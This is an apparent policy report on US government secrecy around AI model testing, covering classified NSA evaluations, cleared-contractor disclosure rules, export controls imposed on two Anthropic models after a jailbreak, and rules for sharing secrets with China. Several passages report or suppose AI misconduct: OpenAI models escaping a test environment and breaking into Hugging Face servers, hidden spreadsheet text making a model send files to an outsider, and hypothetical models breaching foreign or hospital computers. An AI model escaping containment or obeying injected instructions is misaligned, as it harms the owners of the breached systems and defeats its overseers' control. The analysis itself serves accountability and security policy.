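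FOIA's national security exemption covers only information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. By using it for the framework, the government in effect treated as classified a document that its own official had called unclassified three months earlier. The official may have spoken imprecisely in August. Or someone may have classified the framework later, which the White House order on classification allows even after a FOIA request if a senior official directs it document by document. It may also be that only a few lines are secret, perhaps because they refer to the threshold. In that case the government should normally release the rest, but it stated in its letter that it could not reasonably separate out anything for release.

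The letter warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That phrase matches the standard for neither secret nor top secret information, so it doesn't settle the matter.

The exemption for internal deliberations fits the draft order better than the framework, because courts use it mainly to protect advice that officials receive before they make a decision, and the framework was apparently final. The exemption also covers communications with the president and protects them more broadly, so the government may have a better argument on that ground.

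The government said it kept the messages to companies secret because it had chosen the partners from confidential customer lists that developers submitted. The messages date from June 25 to September 17, so officials were approving partners at least five weeks before they finished the framework. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds by November 6.

### What is classified, withheld or unknown

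| Information | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests and the danger threshold | Classified | The June order and officials' statements |
| NSA assessments of particular models | Probably classified | The order allows sharing "as appropriate" |
| CAISI's reports since June | Withheld | Press accounts of a White House instruction |
| The framework | Withheld; classification unclear | An official called it unclassified, then the government cited national security |
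| Names of trusted partners | Withheld; the government also cites national security | The October letter |
| Which models are covered | Unknown | The October letter mentions a covered model but not its name |
| Whether any foreign government has received an assessment | Unknown | No public statement |

The cyber tests fit the premise best, because the NSA has a leading role in them and the process is classified. But the secrecy did not follow automatically from the NSA's involvement. Trump made the process classified in the same order that gave the agency its role, so the case does not show whether either decision would have been enough without the other.

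The premise fits CAISI's reports less well. CAISI, a civilian agency, worked under voluntary agreements with developers, yet its reports became unavailable. A researcher who counted only classified documents would miss them. The premise also includes "controlled" information, but no public evidence shows that anyone formally placed the reports in that category. Officials seem to have simply decided not to publish them.

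The framework is harder to categorize because the government wrote it rather than receiving it through any channel, and its formal status may have changed between August and October. A court ruling that accepts the national security exemption would show how far secrecy can extend from a classified test to the administrative rules around it, while a ruling that rejects it would mean the agency claimed more secrecy than the law allows.

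### The security case

The White House has defended the secrecy only briefly, though a stronger case can be made. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* reports that the White House argues some aspects of the evaluations need to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information.

The secrecy starts with the test questions. Hickok (2026) criticizes the policy in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. The NSA also knows about weaknesses that outsiders don't, and it could hardly build realistic tests from them if it had to publish the tests.

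Hiding the questions also keeps models from learning them in advance, a problem that Max Fenkell, who runs policy at Scale AI, raised with FedScoop. But hiding them doesn't require classification. Scale described its own chemistry data as held out and still published the results. Classification adds background checks and criminal penalties for leaks, which may be worthwhile for questions based on real weaknesses in government networks.

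The names of the trusted partners are sensitive because they would show a thief which companies have access to an unreleased model, and some of those companies probably have weaker security than the developer. Customer lists are also commercially valuable. If the government published them, developers might stop submitting them, since the program is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the related concern that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models would attract attackers.

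The halt to CAISI's reports also made some sense in June. Officials were still designing the classified process and did not yet know which results it would make secret, so a new CAISI report might have irreversibly disclosed one of them. The administration was worried enough about new models that month to place two of Anthropic's under export controls for almost three weeks. But this reasoning supports only a short pause, and the halt was still in place in November, three months after the August 1 deadline for the new process.

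The security case for secrecy is weakest for reports on DeepSeek's open models. Anyone can download and test them, so China would learn little from an American evaluation beyond how the evaluators worked. The case is also fairly weak for much of the framework. Officials have good reason to hide where a developer stores a model under review and who can reach it. But it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how a company applies for a review or how many days the review lasts, and the order already makes the number of days public.

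### Objections and proposed changes

Budd supported the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise. He asked only that CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible", which would still allow some results to be classified. He argued that publishing tests helps the United States compete, because American companies and researchers can use them to improve their own tests and customers can see where Chinese models fall short.

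Other critics object more to unpublished rules than to secret tests. In a post quoted by Forlini, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right also wants the framework published. Large companies have read the rules, but most developers of open models have not, so secrecy may favor the companies that are already ahead.

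Protect Democracy also makes a safety argument. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident on August 26, and two independent research groups published their own analysis the same day. People working to prevent a repeat cannot tell whether the government looks for this kind of behavior in its review. The episode is also evidence that governments may not hold the most useful information about AI incidents, since OpenAI and the investigators it invited gave the public, and therefore China, a detailed account within about six weeks.

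Hickok objects that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs. A developer's own engineers may not learn how their model did on the tests if they lack clearances. She also expects few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them, since it is an intelligence agency. A rival would presumably trust the NSA even less than an ally would.

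The Federation of American Scientists proposes the most detailed changes, which would leave the benchmark classified. It objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers, such as MITRE's security center or MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the tests. These centers already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision about each model. The extra step would take time and money, but the federation considers this manageable.

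It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. A hospital network or power company could see whether it qualified without the government naming the partners it had already chosen. This would meet part of Protect Democracy's request while keeping the customer lists confidential.

Both proposals would make the process more credible to Americans than to a foreign rival. China could learn from a published standard for partners how the US limits early access to dangerous models, which would be somewhat reassuring. Outside assessors would reassure China less. The centers the federation names already work for the agencies whose tests they would check, so China would have little reason to consider them independent.

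## What a cleared AI company may not disclose

An AI company that takes on classified government work accepts limits on what it can disclose, and some of these limits cover information that isn't secret. These limits apply through particular contracts and employees, so the company can still discuss most of what it knows about its commercial models. Export controls and confidentiality agreements can restrict a company whether or not it does classified work. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models without classifying either one.

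### Clearing a company and its staff

The US government shares classified information with private companies through the National Industrial Security Program. The program's rules, set out in eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), apply to every executive agency and to every company that receives classified information from one. The manual defines a "classified contract" as any contract, license, agreement or grant that requires a company to have access to classified information, so an unpaid research agreement can count. A developer that lends a model to an agency would come under the manual if its own staff had to see classified test questions. It probably would not if government staff ran the tests and told the company nothing classified.

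A company can't apply for clearance on its own. An agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it because the company needs access to specific classified information. One of five agencies, usually the Defense Department, then decides whether to grant a facility clearance, which covers the company as a whole. The company must be organized under US law, operate in the United States and have a record of honest dealing. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official who guards against insider threats all need personal clearances.

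Other employees must meet the usual conditions for access: a clearance, a need for the information and a nondisclosure agreement. The company must request as few clearances as it can and may not keep a reserve of cleared staff. Most of the people who train, test and write about a large developer's models will therefore probably never see classified information. Limiting the number of cleared staff in this way may do more to contain secrecy than any rule about documents.

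The government also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence. SmallGovCon's *Proposed Updates to DFARS Regarding Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* quotes the test, which is whether a foreign interest could direct the company's management or operations in a way that might expose secrets or harm the contract. That power could come from shares, a contract or influence over board seats. AI developers have raised large sums abroad, including from Gulf sovereign wealth funds, but a small investor with no say in management would not normally cause a company to fail the test. A company with a more powerful foreign owner can sometimes keep its clearance through a proxy agreement, which gives the owner's votes to cleared American citizens.

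In May 2026 the Defense Department proposed to extend these checks to unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million. DLA Piper's *DoD proposes major expansion of FOCI requirements to uncleared contractors* (2026) estimates that the rule would reach tens of thousands of previously unchecked companies. The rule would exempt commercial products and services, so it should not cover most sales of an ordinary chatbot. The department took comments until July 6, according to the Federal Register's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2026).

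### What the contract restricts

Each classified contract comes with a list of what is secret, usually on DD Form 254. Guidance from the Department of the Army (2014) treats the form as no less important than any other specification in the contract. The form sets the level and types of classified information the company may handle and points to the guidance for marking new documents. *§ 117.13 Classification* (eCFR) requires the list to identify the specific elements that need protection. The agency decides what the list says, but it may let the company help draft it, which gives an AI developer a chance to argue for narrow wording.

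eCFR's *§ 117.15 Safeguarding classified information* requires a company to get approval before it tells the public anything "pertaining to a classified contract", even if the information is unclassified. This includes sales brochures and reports to stockholders. The company must also submit any later additions to an approved text.

How much of an AI company's commercial work the rule covers depends on what "pertains" to a contract. A safety report on a model that anyone can buy pertains to the product, and it would be hard to argue that the rule covers the report just because an agency also uses the product in secret. A test that the company ran to win or carry out the contract clearly pertains to it. A blog post about how well the model handles military maintenance records would be harder to classify if the company had learned this from a classified customer and then repeated the test on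 public data. A cautious company would submit the post for review.

The company also needs permission to share classified information with other parts of the government. If it learns something classified under a contract with the NSA, it can't tell the State Department unless the NSA, or whichever agency has authority over the information, specifically agrees. So if an agency has told a developer something classified about the developer's own model, American diplomats preparing for talks with China might have to get that information from the agency instead of the developer.

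The rules are stricter for foreign recipients. The contract must provide for the disclosure, and the responsible agency must authorize it in writing. According to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile, a cleared company can hire a foreign subcontractor for classified work, but it must first verify that it may release the information to a foreign person and then write security terms into the agreement. DSCU (2024), the Pentagon's school for staff who manage foreign arms sales, teaches that access must benefit the United States and that the recipient must protect the information adequately. China would have great difficulty meeting the second requirement.

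A foreign official who wants to see classified material at a company normally applies through their own government. American officials can approve the visit, refuse it or take no position. If they take no position, the company can still host the visitor, but it needs an export authorization for any controlled information it plans to share. A visit that involves only public information needs neither government approval nor an export authorization, so a cleared developer could show Chinese researchers its published safety tests.

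### Penalties

A company that is unable or unwilling to protect secrets can lose its clearance, and must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. The government can also "invalidate" the clearance, which in effect suspends it. The company then can't win new classified contracts, but may continue existing ones if the agency agrees. For a developer with a large defense business, either step could cost more than a fine.

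Individuals can lose their clearances and go to prison, but no US law makes every disclosure of classified information a crime. Under the Espionage Act, giving national defense information to someone who isn't entitled to it carries up to ten years in prison. A related law sets the same maximum for disclosing secrets about codes and intercepted communications. Giving defense information to a foreign government can carry life imprisonment or, in some cases, death, if the person intends the information to help a foreign nation or has reason to believe that it will. An employee who gave Chinese officials a secret test result to calm their fears could therefore be guilty of this crime, even without meaning to harm the United States.

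### An engineer who finds the same weakness twice

Suppose a company sells a public model and has adapted a copy for a military agency under a classified contract. A cleared engineer on the project learns that text hidden in a spreadsheet can make the agency's copy send files to an outsider. The contract lists weaknesses in the agency's system as secret. A month later she finds that the same trick works on the public model. The company wants to fix the fault and warn its customers.

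The rules favor the company when it develops information outside a classified contract. Under the eCFR's section on classification, such information can be classified only if it incorporates classified information that the company had already received and also meets the usual condition of government ownership or control. A company's test of its own product would normally fail the second condition.

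If an agency has already identified the information as classified, the company has to follow the existing guidance. It is difficult to decide whether the fault in the public model is new information or the same classified information in another form. If the agency is publicly known to use a version of this model, a public warning would suggest that its version has the same fault. The warning would reveal much less about the agency if its use of the model were secret.

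How she found the fault also matters. If it turned up in tests that the company runs on every new release, the company has good evidence that its commercial work would have exposed the fault anyway. If she tried the trick because she remembered it from the secret project, she has arguably restated classified information, even though she typed it into a public product. A colleague without a clearance who found the fault independently could report it immediately.

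If the engineer thinks her finding may be secret, she has to submit it to the agency. Until the agency decides, she can't explain it to uncleared colleagues, who probably maintain the public model. She could suggest that they test for hidden instructions in general, but telling them to try spreadsheets might reveal the secret. Customers would remain exposed during the review.

The agency would usually have a reason to answer quickly, since the repair could also protect its own system. But an intelligence agency might prefer to delay if it hoped to exploit the fault in foreign targets' copies of the model. The company can formally challenge a decision it considers wrong. If the agency doesn't respond within 120 days, the company can appeal to an interagency panel, and the government may not punish the company for appealing. However, 120 days is a long time to leave a security fault unrepaired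 in a product that millions of people may use.

In this case, the engineer's memory of classified work restricts what the company can disclose about one fault in its public model. The company can still test the model and describe everything else about it. Separate teams for classified and commercial work would avoid the problem, but the company's best security engineers could then work on only one of the two.

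### Restrictions on unclassified information

Controlled unclassified information can include information that a company holds on the government's behalf. The eCFR definition excludes information on a company's own systems that neither came from the government nor was created for it. A developer can therefore publish a test result from its own servers as ordinary business information, even though an agency that received the result in confidence may have to treat its copy as controlled.

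Defense contracts can restrict a company even when they involve no secrets. The Association of American Universities' *Security Controls Chart*, a list of research security rules, includes a standard clause that bars a contractor from giving anyone outside its organization unclassified information about the contract or a related program without written approval. The clause makes exceptions for information that is already public and for some basic research. Because it covers "anyone", a company would need the same approval to share the information privately with a foreign government as to publish it.

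Export controls apply even to companies with no government contracts. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, cover a list of military items and services, along with related technical data. A general chatbot isn't on the list, but a model built to guide a weapon could be, and so could instructions for connecting an ordinary model to a weapon. US policy is to refuse licenses for such exports to China. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover less sensitive goods, software and technology, including items with both civilian and military uses.

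A company can export technology without sending it abroad. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen without permanent residence in the US, the law treats this as an export to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce assigns the export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. AI companies employ many foreign nationals, so an export control on a model can determine which employees may work on it. A criminal violation of either set of rules can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

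The EAR generally do not apply to published information. A company could therefore post an unclassified technical paper publicly without a license, but need one to give the paper to a Chinese official before publication if it contained controlled technology. Few test scores would count as technology, since a score alone doesn't help anyone build or use anything, but a detailed account of how a company trained its safeguards might count.

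The government also has to protect what companies give it. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made it easier for agencies to withhold such information from people requesting federal records. The court held that business information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Test access under the June executive order comes with confidentiality requirements, so much of what developers hand over would probably count as confidential. The company can waive this protection. An official might therefore need the developer's consent to tell China about a private model's safeguards, even if nothing about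 them was classified.

### Several restrictions on one report

Suppose an agency and a developer write a joint report on how well a military version of a model resists attack. The report could contain information under five separate restrictions:

| Restriction | What it covers in the report | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The agency's secret tests and their results | The agency that classified them |
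| Controlled unclassified information | Unclassified details of the agency's network | The agency responsible for that information |
| Contract terms on disclosure | Anything about the contract that isn't already public | The agency's contracting office |
| Export controls | Technical data on adapting the model for military use | The State or Commerce Department, by granting a license |
| Trade-secret protection | The developer's training methods | The developer |

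Even after the agency declassifies the tests and results, the eCFR's safeguarding rules require the company to get approval before publishing them, as it would for other unclassified information about the contract. If any of the declassified passages qualify as controlled unclassified information, the agency must also lift that control and review them for public release.

American officials who wanted to give a Chinese delegation the full report would also have to satisfy export controls and get the developer's consent to share its methods. Any of these requirements could hold up the report. The officials would have less to resolve if they removed the training methods and military technical data, but the Chinese side would then find the remaining results harder to check.

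### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners who defend computer networks. Amazon researchers then bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, which is known as a jailbreak, and got the model to identify several software flaws. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House, according to a PBS report by Sy and Hudgins.

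On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign national, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

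Lutnick used a procedure that lets Commerce impose a license requirement on a single company by private letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never issued one this broad. The letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

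Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that the letter warned of that risk.

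Lawyers found both grounds doubtful. The military intelligence rule covers particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from all countries, including Canada and Britain. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if they don't receive the underlying technology or source code. Fable 5's users receive its answers but not its weights. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

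Commerce could reply that access to a model can transfer some of its abilities, because a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. This argument probably wouldn't persuade a court, according to the Harvard Law Review. People can also, with difficulty, work backward from a finished program to its source code, yet Commerce doesn't treat showing someone the finished program as releasing the code.

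In a June 18 letter from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of the House asked Commerce whether it had followed the public notice process that the 2018 act requires. Five days later, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The restrictions ended a week after that, which may have left the court little to decide.

The export controls lasted 18 days and ended in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick exempted approved partners of Mythos 5, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list of partners "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, he withdrew the license requirement for both models in a letter that Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes.

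By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It maintained that the original problem was minor. All eight other models it had tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the one working demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report.

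Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the directive was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that CAISI handles such evaluations. He also confirmed that no other department had to review the letter before it went out, according to S&P Global (2026). Without that requirement, such a letter is much faster to issue than an ordinary licensing decision, but fewer people can catch a mistake.

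The directive restricted access to the models but did not stop Anthropic from talking about them. Anthropic described the jailbreak, disputed its importance and published comparisons with other models. But a Chinese evaluator would have needed a license to use either model. If the United States wanted to reassure China by letting Chinese experts test an American model, a control like this would be an obstacle, even though the model and the results were unclassified.

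### Export controls on model weights today

As of early December 2026, no US export rule specifically requires a license for AI model weights. The Biden administration created one in January 2025 in its AI Diffusion Rule, which covered the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO, the government's auditor. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the rule and removed the entry for model weights from the control list, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms.

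Developers still can't send weights to anyone they like, because general restrictions on exports to military users and blacklisted organizations remain. ITAR could also cover weights built for a weapon, and Commerce could send another private letter. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if the companies stay outside the voluntary process in the June order.

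The November rule restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips by requiring a license to ship the chips to a data center that will serve those companies on a large scale. Commerce can do this without claiming that the remote use is an export, so the rule doesn't settle whether using a model remotely counts as one. A future control on weights could also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech but argues that any licensing system should include free speech protections.

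### What the company can still say

A cleared company can normally announce that it has won a classified contract and describe the subject in general terms, provided the subject isn't secret. It can also disclose the type of contract, whether it will hire people for the work, and usually the total value. The contracting agency can forbid these disclosures. The company may not use its facility clearance in advertising, though it can mention in a job posting that the position requires a personal clearance.

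A cleared company can say far more about its commercial models. Unless a contract or export control applies, it can publish their weights, safeguard designs, accident reports and its own test results, or give them directly to a foreign government. It can also describe government testing if the information is unclassified and the company hasn't agreed to keep it private. Anthropic did so on June 30, when it reported that CAISI researchers had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. Three weeks earlier, officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its own assessments. Readers got CAISI's favorable conclusion from the company it had evaluated, without the test data they would need to judge that conclusion.

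Anthropic has also promised to show the government its reports on model misuse before publishing them. It did not mention any government power to block publication in its announcement. A company that relies on the government for contracts and export licenses might still leave out something that would annoy officials. Outsiders would find such omissions hard to detect, though Anthropic publicly criticized the June directive on the day it arrived, while both of its newest models were offline.

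## Who can release secret information to a rival government

If a US agency wants China to know a classified test score, it can declassify the score for everyone or make a foreign disclosure, which keeps the score secret from other governments and the American public. The rules for foreign disclosure are designed for friendly governments, so telling a rival usually requires an exception or an order from the president.

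### Telling a rival but not the public

Foreign disclosure is often a better way to reassure a rival than declassification. Suppose an American model escapes from a test and breaks into computers in Shanghai through an unpatched software flaw. Explaining the incident privately would let Chinese engineers fix the flaw without revealing it to criminals. A government can also admit a mistake in private with less embarrassment, and it can share a minor fact first to see how the other side treats it.

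Sharing secret information with a rival government but not the public reduces accountability at home. Chinese officials could learn things about an American model that voters, most members of Congress and the developer's own uncleared engineers don't know. Americans couldn't judge whether their negotiators had given away too much or misled the other side. If someone requested the same score under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency would have to argue that releasing it would damage national security, even though it had already given the score to China, the country it had most reason to keep it from.

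Secrecy can also make a disclosure less convincing. If a government publishes a score, the developer, academics and former officials can dispute it, so a rival has some reason to believe a score that nobody disputes. A score shared privately doesn't get this check. The United States could also do little to punish a Chinese official who published a privately shared score.

### Who can declassify

Under Executive Order 13526, the official who first classified information can declassify it if they still hold the same post and the authority to classify. That official's successor or supervisor can also declassify it, as can anyone the agency has authorized in writing. The order also lets the Director of National Intelligence declassify information about intelligence sources and methods after consulting the agency it came from.

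These officials must declassify information once it no longer meets the conditions for secrecy. The order presumes that information that still meets them needs continued protection, but in exceptional cases an agency can release it if a senior official decides that the public interest outweighs the expected damage. An official might argue, for example, that publishing a score would lower the risk of war. The order gives nobody a right to challenge the decision in court. China can't request a declassification review from the NSA, because the order excludes foreign governments from requesting reviews by intelligence agencies.

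### Rules written for allies

An agency can pass another agency's secret to a foreign government if the agency that produced it consents. Without that consent, it needs a statute, a directive or an instruction from the president that allows the disclosure.

The National Disclosure Policy, or NDP-1, sets more detailed rules for military secrets. It covers every department that releases classified military information abroad, according to DSCA's *National Policy and Procedures for the Disclosure of Classified Military Information*. The policy sets the highest level of classified information that officials may share with each eligible government. To be eligible, a country must regularly exchange military secrets with the United States and have shown that it can and will protect them, so China almost certainly doesn't qualify.

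DoD's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) applies the policy to the armed forces and defense agencies. The official who authorizes a disclosure must represent the part of the department that produced the information, and the disclosure must meet five criteria:

| Criterion | Typical case for an ally | Possible case for China |
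|---|---|---|
| It fits US foreign policy toward the recipient | The ally has compatible military and political aims | It serves a specific diplomatic purpose, such as preventing a war by mistake |
| It fits US military security | The damage from a leak would be tolerable | The damage would be tolerable even if China's military used the information |
| The recipient will protect the information about as well as the US does | A security agreement and past inspections | Hard to show |
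| The US gains at least as much as it gives | Joint defense, or information in return | Similar information from China, or a lower risk of conflict |
| It includes only what the purpose requires | A maintenance manual without design data | A test score without the tasks |

The criterion about protection shows most clearly that the policy was written with allies in mind. It addresses the danger that someone will steal the information from the recipient. China might guard an American test score very well, but the main danger would be China's own use of it. The rule about individuals has the same problem. Before a foreign official sees anything, that official's government must confirm in writing that the person has a clearance and will follow American security requirements. China could vouch for its officials' loyalty, but that would not ease the Pentagon's concern about how China itself would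 use the information.

The directive also includes a wartime shortcut that lets a senior US commander share even top secret information with an allied force taking part in an operation when fighting has begun or is imminent. It has no such shortcut for sharing information with an enemy, although a quick private explanation might do the most good at that moment.

Still, the policy doesn't rule out sharing secret information with an adversary. A specific diplomatic purpose can satisfy the foreign policy criterion, and an exchange of information can satisfy the benefits criterion. A limited swap of test results could plausibly meet both.

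### Asking for an exception

The secretary of defense, the deputy secretary, and an interagency committee called the National Military Information Disclosure Policy Committee can each grant exceptions to the policy. Anyone requesting an exception must explain which criteria the disclosure fails to meet and why it should go ahead anyway. They must also cite a supporting high-level policy decision, analyze what would happen if the information got out, and include the views of the US embassy and the regional military commander. The committee needs ten full working days. According to a handbook hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the committee reports its exceptions to the National Security Council each year.

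An exception can cover one briefing or continue for years, subject to annual review. A continuing exception would suit the incident channel, because officials could decide in advance which facts a notice may contain. Officials have usually used continuing exceptions for long projects with allies, such as building a weapon together.

DoD forbids disclosing information that several departments control unless all of them agree, so releasing a score from the June order's classified tests could require the consent of the Treasury and CISA's parent department as well as the Pentagon. The directive also requires approval before anyone makes a proposal that could lead to the disclosure of military secrets, to avoid giving foreign governments a false impression of what they might receive.

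These rules may not cover a given AI score. In an old memo, the CIA stressed that the committee's role depends on the word "military". The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so its tests of commercial models probably count as military, although they don't clearly fit any of the policy's eight categories, such as munitions or combined operations. A classified Commerce Department finding probably wouldn't count, and the general rule about the originating agency's consent would apply instead.

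Intelligence has its own release procedure. *Beyond NOFORN* (Corbett and Danoy, 2022) explains that the heads of intelligence agencies and their disclosure officers decide what to share, and that they must expect an identifiable benefit to the United States. Agencies should generally answer routine requests within seven working days. Corbett is a former British intelligence officer who worked inside the American system, and Danoy managed US intelligence on Europe. They found sharing slow and uneven even with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, partly because analysts can avoid risk by marking a report as closed to all foreigners. One former official they interviewed said the United States has no sharing policies, only security policies with exceptions for sharing. A rival government can expect more difficulty than these close allies have.

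### Nuclear secrets

Separate rules apply to Restricted Data, the nuclear information that the Atomic Energy Act makes secret. These rules would matter if an agency tested whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon. The Energy Department decides whether it can publish such data without undue risk. The Defense Department must agree if the data mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, and the president settles any dispute between them. To share the data with a foreign government without publishing it, officials generally need a formal agreement for cooperation. For weapons data, the main route is open only to countries that make a substantial contribution to mutual defense, so China does not qualify.

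In 1994 Congress also let the president authorize the disclosure of Restricted Data to another country, even one that isn't an ally, if that country needs it to verify a treaty or keep track of weapons and nuclear material. Congress has therefore accepted that reassuring a rival can justify sharing some of America's most sensitive secrets. It has not passed a similar provision for AI.

### Can the president simply lift the secrecy?

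Someone could object that classification can't stop the president from disclosing anything. Most of the rules come from an executive order, which the president can change and which already lets the president direct disclosure abroad. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about a security clearance, the Supreme Court traced the power to control such information mainly to the president's role as commander in chief. On this view, if China learns nothing about an American model, it is because the president prefers that.

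Corbett and Danoy note that the United States greatly expanded intelligence sharing after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and again over Ukraine, including with unusual partners. They conclude that the restrictions on sharing are "self-imposed and malleable". Classification therefore does not make disclosure to China legally impossible.

A president might approve one disclosure before a summit but won't personally review routine exchanges, such as the score of every new model. Without an instruction from above, staff need the consent of the agency that produced the information, whose officials risk more by agreeing than by refusing. The president could issue a standing order that covers a whole class of information, such as incident notices, so that the agencies would argue only once, over the order's wording.

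The notification system for AI incidents, which *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) describes as a US proposal, would have to work much faster than the committee's ten working days, since Chinese officials might decide within hours that an intrusion was an attack. The classification order's emergency clause lets an agency head share secrets with people who aren't normally eligible if there is an imminent threat to life or if defense of the homeland requires it. The information stays classified, and the agency must keep the disclosure as small as possible. The clause doesn't exclude foreigners. It might cover a warning about a model that was disabling hospitals, but it would be harder to apply to a model that was only copying files.

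In March 2024, American officials warned Russia that extremists might attack a large gathering in Moscow. About two weeks later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall there. The White House said it had acted under its "duty to warn" policy, which directs intelligence agencies to pass on warnings of threatened killing, serious injury or kidnapping. Officials could act quickly because they already had a procedure, and AI incidents that endanger only computers would need a separate one. Even a timely warning may fail. Three days before the attack, President Putin publicly compared such Western warnings to blackmail.

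Declassification also leaves some restrictions in place, including trade-secret protection and the confidentiality that the June order promised developers. Export controls are less of an obstacle, since the president can tell the Commerce Department to issue a license. The defense authorization act for 2000 bars the secretary of defense from approving contacts with China's military that would create a national security risk by exposing certain subjects, including advanced military capabilities. Declassifying a document about one of those subjects would not necessarily make a contact lawful.

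Sharing secrets may also hurt a president politically. In May 2017, Trump told Russia's foreign minister and ambassador about an Islamic State plot involving laptop bombs, using intelligence that an ally had supplied. He said he had an "absolute right" to share it, and his legal power to do so was not seriously in doubt. But members of both parties criticized him, and the episode gave allies a reason to hold back information. A president who gave China a secret American test score would probably face a similar reaction, and would find it hard to defend the decision without revealing the score.

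### China's rules

China's State Secrets Law covers facts whose disclosure could harm the country's security or interests in areas such as politics, the economy, defense and diplomacy. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) compares the current text with the 2010 version. The law's categories include "secret matters in science and technology", and the state secrecy agency can add others. The law has three levels of secrecy, which normally last up to 10, 20 and 30 years. The revision took effect in May 2024, and JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家秘密保護法* (2026), a translation by Japan's trade promotion agency, still listed it as the latest version in March 2026.

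Chinese officials decide what is secret by consulting official lists, much as Americans consult classification guides. *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), from China's National Administration of State Secrets Protection, requires each list to give every secret item's name and level, how long it stays secret and who may know it. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, sets the scope of military secrets. The law requires officials to publish these rules only "within the relevant scope", so foreigners may be unable to check whether AI test results are on a list.

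Foreigners also have difficulty finding out who can approve a disclosure abroad. Under the 2010 law, an organization had to seek approval from the relevant department of the State Council, China's cabinet, or of a provincial government, and sign a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. The 2024 law instead requires it to follow "relevant state provisions". The State Council's implementing regulations, *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), require a review and assessment as well as a confidentiality agreement, but do not name the approving body. They also bar anyone from carrying top secret documents out of the country unless other state rules allow it.

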